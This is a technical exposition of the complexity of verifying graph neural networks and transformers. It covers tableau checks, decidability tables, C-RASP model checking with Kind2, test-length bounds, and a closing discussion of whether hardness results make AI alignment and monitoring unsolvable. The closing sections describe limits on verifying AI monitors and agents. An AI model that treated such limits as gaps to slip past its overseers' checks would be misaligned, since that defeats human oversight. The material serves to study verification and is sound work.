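The network can miss a violation exactly when the formula Violation ∧ ¬Alarm is satisfiable, meaning that it is true at some node of some graph. The tableau method, which Schwarzentruber describes for modal logics, tries to build such a graph. Alarm can be false in three ways. The node could have fewer than two secret neighbours or be audited, but both of these contradict Violation. The node could also have an audited neighbour, which leads to no contradiction, so the method produces an unaudited program linked to two secret stores, one of them audited. On this graph p and q are both 1, so the alarm stays at 0.

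The developers can repair the network by removing q. Every attempt to satisfy Violation ∧ ¬Alarm then ends in a contradiction, which proves that the network never misses a violation in a graph of any size. Checking Alarm ∧ ¬Violation in the same way shows that it never raises a false alarm either.

Some networks compare counts, such as the number of secret stores and the number of auditors, and describing them requires the modal logic with linear inequalities. The solver must then also enforce facts about counting. For example, the secret and non-secret neighbours must add up to the same total as the audited and unaudited ones. One way to do this is to give each combination of labels a variable that counts the neighbours with that combination. With 20 labels there are over a million combinations, but if a formula containing d different counts has a solution, it has one in which at most 2d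 log₂(4d) of them occur. For ten counts, this is 106.

The weights of a trained network are rarely whole numbers. If they are multiples of 0.01, an entry can take about a million values after three layers, and a direct translation needs a case for each. Translation can therefore be difficult even before the solver starts.

### Which graph networks a solver can handle

How hard it is to verify a network depends on its design. A PSPACE problem needs at most polynomial memory, a NEXPTIME problem at most exponential time if the algorithm may guess, and an EXPSPACE problem at most exponential memory. The hardest problems in a class are called complete. It is proven, without relying on any unproved assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-complete or EXPSPACE-complete problem. If a problem is undecidable, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

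The next table concerns whether any graph can set off a network's alarm. The first three rows come from Schwarzentruber's summary of *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024).

| Graph network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Values capped by σ | PSPACE-complete |
| ReLU, directed graphs | NEXPTIME-complete, or NP-complete for a fixed number of layers |
| ReLU, undirected graphs | Undecidable |
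| Fixed number of bits, no readout | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, with readout | Decidable but highly intractable |

ReLU is harder than σ because its values can grow without limit. The direction of the links matters because a solver can choose each node's successors on a directed graph without accounting for links back. On an undirected graph, a node is also a neighbour of each of its neighbours, so every choice affects the ones before it.

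Actual hardware uses a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) show in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* that verification then needs only polynomial memory for any reasonable activation function. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) gives the result for networks with readout.

Restricting the graphs can help verification as much as restricting the network. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no algorithm can verify all networks that use ReLU units, allow arbitrary numbers as labels, and classify whole graphs of unlimited size. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about matching strings, and builds a network that gives a particular output exactly on graphs that encode a solution.

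Verification becomes possible if the network classifies single nodes and the number of neighbours per node is limited. With two layers and at most five neighbours per node, a node's classification depends on at most 26 nodes, so there are finitely many graph shapes to check. A company could impose such a limit on its permission graph.

### Transformers and numerical precision

For transformers, the corresponding question is whether any trace leads to a given verdict. Verifying a monitor for the order rule, for example, means checking whether it accepts any trace in which a payment comes before the first approval. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows how the answer depends on precision and trace length.

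| Transformer | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Average-hard attention, exact numbers | Undecidable |
| The same, precision proportional to log n | Undecidable |
| Either of these, traces of at most n events | NP-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, periodic position vectors | In NEXPTIME |

The third row gives the complexity in terms of n itself. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete when complexity is measured in terms of the number of digits in n, which is only five for a limit of 10,000 events.

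Tie-breaking also affects how hard verification is. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that the question is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention, even if all heads break ties to the right. If all heads look backwards and break ties to the left, the question is in NEXPTIME. Breaking ties to the right is what lets a transformer find the latest permission setting, and so check the last-setting rule, but it also makes the transformer harder to verify.

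### Small networks with enormous formulas

Verifying a transformer takes a lot of computation because the transformer can be far smaller than any equivalent formula, a property theorists call succinctness. Bergsträßer and colleagues demonstrate succinctness with transformers that count to very large numbers.

Suppose a log consists of cells, each with an n-bit address. At the start of each cell, a head finds the latest earlier address and checks that the new one is larger by one. When the addresses reach their maximum, they start again at zero, so the log forms rows of 2ⁿ cells. Another head finds the latest earlier cell with the same address as the current one, which is the cell directly above it. The transformer can therefore compare each row with the previous one.

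If each cell also contains one binary digit, each row is a binary number with 2ⁿ digits. The transformer can accept only logs in which the first row is zero, each later row is one more than the row above, and the last row is all ones. The shortest accepted log has 65,536 rows when n = 4, where each row has 16 digits, and more than 10⁷⁷ rows when n = 8. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with n.

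The shortest trace the transformer accepts is doubly exponentially long in the transformer's size. If an LTL formula accepts any trace, it accepts one at most exponentially long in the formula's size, so an equivalent formula must be exponentially larger than the transformer. If a finite automaton accepts any trace, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, so an equivalent automaton must be doubly exponentially larger. A fixed-precision recurrent network with m bits of state has only 2ᵐ states, so an equivalent network must be exponentially larger.

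Bergsträßer and colleagues translate any hard-attention transformer into an LTL formula of at most exponential size. An earlier method by Yang and colleagues could produce a doubly exponential formula. LTL solvers need memory polynomial in the size of the formula, so translating a transformer and then running a solver needs memory exponential in the size of the transformer. Every LTL formula also has an equivalent transformer of polynomial size, so a developer who starts with a formula and compiles it into a network avoids the exponential translation.

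### Transformer programs that a tool can check

Jiang and colleagues built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP, the counting language that matches softmax transformers with exact sums inside attention. Their tool translates a program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, in which a running count takes one line:

    payments = (0 -> pre(payments)) + (if event = pay then 1 else 0)

Here "pre" means the value at the previous event, and "0 ->" supplies the starting value. The existing model checker Kind2 then tries to prove that a condition holds at every point of every trace. If the condition fails, Kind2 can return a trace as a counterexample. For instance, if one program checks the budget rule and another compares only the final totals, the trace "pay, approve" shows that they differ.

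The tool can also write programs. It starts with a program and changes one line at a time, keeping every improvement and sometimes accepting a worse program so that the search doesn't get stuck. The basic test used 1,000 labelled strings of up to 100 symbols for each of 18 languages, with a fifth of the strings held back for evaluation. For 13 of the languages, the search found a program that was right on all the strings, in between 1.6 and 90 seconds.

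A perfect score on examples does not prove a program correct, so two further applications combine the search with Kind2. In program minimization, the tool searches for a smaller program equivalent to a given one. In constrained learning, it searches for a program that fits labelled examples and accepts only traces that a given specification allows. Whenever Kind2 finds a counterexample, the search continues with that trace as a new example. The table gives search and verification times in seconds for five of the languages.

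| Language | Minimization | Constrained learning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4.8 + 19.9 | 61.4 + 8.9 |
| Brackets of one type, any depth | 27.7 + 41.7 | Not within 300 |
| Three blocks of equal length | 88.7 + 42.4 | Not within 300 |
| Brackets nested at most 2 deep | 63.9 + 90.8 | 68.5 + 48.2 |
| Brackets nested at most 12 deep | Not within 300 | Not within 300 |

Minimization succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages and constrained learning for 11. The bracket language in the second row resembles the budget rule. From examples alone, the search found a program for it that was right on 99.5 per cent of the evaluation strings. Minimization took 21 rounds but produced a program that Kind2 proved equivalent to the specification.

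These results apply to C-RASP programs, not to trained transformers. Jiang and colleagues point out that existing translations into C-RASP work only for a class of idealized transformers, and say they know of no way to extract a C-RASP program from a trained one. A company can use a verified program as its monitor, but it cannot yet use this tool to certify a transformer it has already trained.

### How long a test must be

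Testing avoids translation. Suppose we know that the correct rule has a C-RASP program of at most a certain size, and that the learned checker is equivalent to a program within the same limit. There are only finitely many such programs. Any two that are not equivalent have a shortest trace on which they disagree. Let N be the length of the longest of these traces. If the checker is right on every trace of up to N events, it is right on all traces.

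Such an N always exists, but developers would have to calculate it to use it. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can calculate it for C-RASP in general, even for programs of depth two. As the allowed size increases, N grows faster than any computable function. This also explains why Huang and colleagues' guarantee that an idealized learner eventually handles longer traces gives no general formula for the training length required.

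The proof starts from polynomial equations such as x · y = z. Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can decide whether a system of such equations has a solution in whole numbers. A C-RASP program can check a proposed solution if a trace writes it out in the right form. For 2 × 3 = 6, the trace is

    x x   z z y Z Z Y   z z y Z Z Y   z z y Z Z Y

with two x's, three y's and six z's. At every y, the program checks that the z's so far exceed the Z's by the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that there are as many z's as Z's. Together with a check on the order of the symbols, this forces every block of z's to be as long as the block of x's, so the number of z's must be the product. Further equations get their own segments of the trace, and the program checks that each variable has the same value in all segments.

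Such a program accepts some trace exactly when the equations have a solution. If N were computable, we could compare the program, on all traces of up to N events, with one that rejects every trace, and so find out whether a solution exists. That would contradict Matiyasevich's result.

Testing therefore does not get around the limits of proof. Chen, Ma and Li showed in 2025 that a sufficient test length is computable for a class of checkers exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two of them are equivalent. If we can compute the length, we can decide equivalence by testing every trace up to that length. If we can decide equivalence, we can find the shortest trace that separates each non-equivalent pair up to a given size, and the longest of these traces gives the test length. Chen, Ma and Li also found computable lengths for C-RASP programs of depth one and for some of depth two.

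Yang and colleagues obtain a computable sufficient length for the positive fragment of C-RASP, in which a program can compare counts with fixed numbers but not with one another. This fragment matches softmax transformers that round every number. The sufficient length is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need a length that great. For example, a short program can check whether a log contains at least 2²⁰ payments. A checker that rejects everything agrees with this program on every log of up to 1,048,575 events, because those logs are too short to contain that many payments.

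Even at this length, there are far too many possible traces to test them all. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial number of well-chosen examples could be enough.

### What a more expressive checker costs

The next table combines these results for three kinds of transformer without position vectors. Size means the size of the transformer.

| Transformer | Example rules it can check | Does it accept any trace? | Sufficient test length |
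|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, every number rounded | Order | In NEXPTIME | Exponential in size |
| Hard attention, rightmost ties | Order, last-setting | EXPSPACE-complete | Doubly exponential in size |
| Softmax, exact sums inside attention | Order, budget | Undecidable | Not computable |

The other two designs can each check an example rule that the rounded softmax transformer cannot, but both are harder to certify. A company that needs only one-time approvals has a reason to choose the weaker design, because the ability to compare unlimited counts would make general verification impossible and would not help check the company's rule.

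However, how hard verification is depends on more than expressive power. A finite automaton with five states can check the key-swap rule, which none of these three transformers can, yet an algorithm can compare two deterministic automata in polynomial time. Automata are easy to verify because they list all their states explicitly, but some rules need too many states to list. For a rule that needs only a few, such as the last-setting rule, an automaton is small and easy to verify. The budget rule needs an unlimited count, but a five-line program can express it, and a tool may be able to verify that program even though no algorithm can verify all programs.

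### Whether hardness makes alignment unsolvable

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses hardness results, including the one for hard-attention transformers, to argue against general guarantees of alignment. Großmann also cites a proof by Agarwal that checking a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can simulate any Turing machine. These are worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges, and they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. But Großmann considers the worst case the right standard for a general guarantee, which must also hold in rare and difficult situations.

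The results rule out a procedure that certifies every network of an expressive class. Developers rarely need one, because they can choose which network to deploy. If a solver finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, they can simplify the network and try again. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that undecidability does not rule out methods that sometimes give no answer. Engineers already verify hardware and communication protocols this way, although checking them against LTL formulas is PSPACE-complete.

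Some of the hardness also comes from cases that do not matter in practice. Transformers that count rows are hard to analyse because the shortest trace they accept can be longer than any log that will ever exist. If traces have a maximum length, the problem drops to NP-complete, and solvers can often handle large NP-complete problems.

Großmann's argument is stronger for the systems that people most want to align. A language model with chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can verify all such models over unlimited inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues also report that practical tools have made substantial progress on feed-forward networks, which have an annual verification competition, but that transformers are largely out of reach.

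Großmann also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann objects that its guarantees depend on the specification and the world model being right. This objection would hold even if verification were instantaneous.

A company can still verify the monitor without verifying the agent. Großmann cites a result by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can decide whether an action will cause harm. Checking a log for past violations of the budget rule requires no such prediction. A verified program can do this however complex the agent is, as long as the log is complete and correctly labeled.
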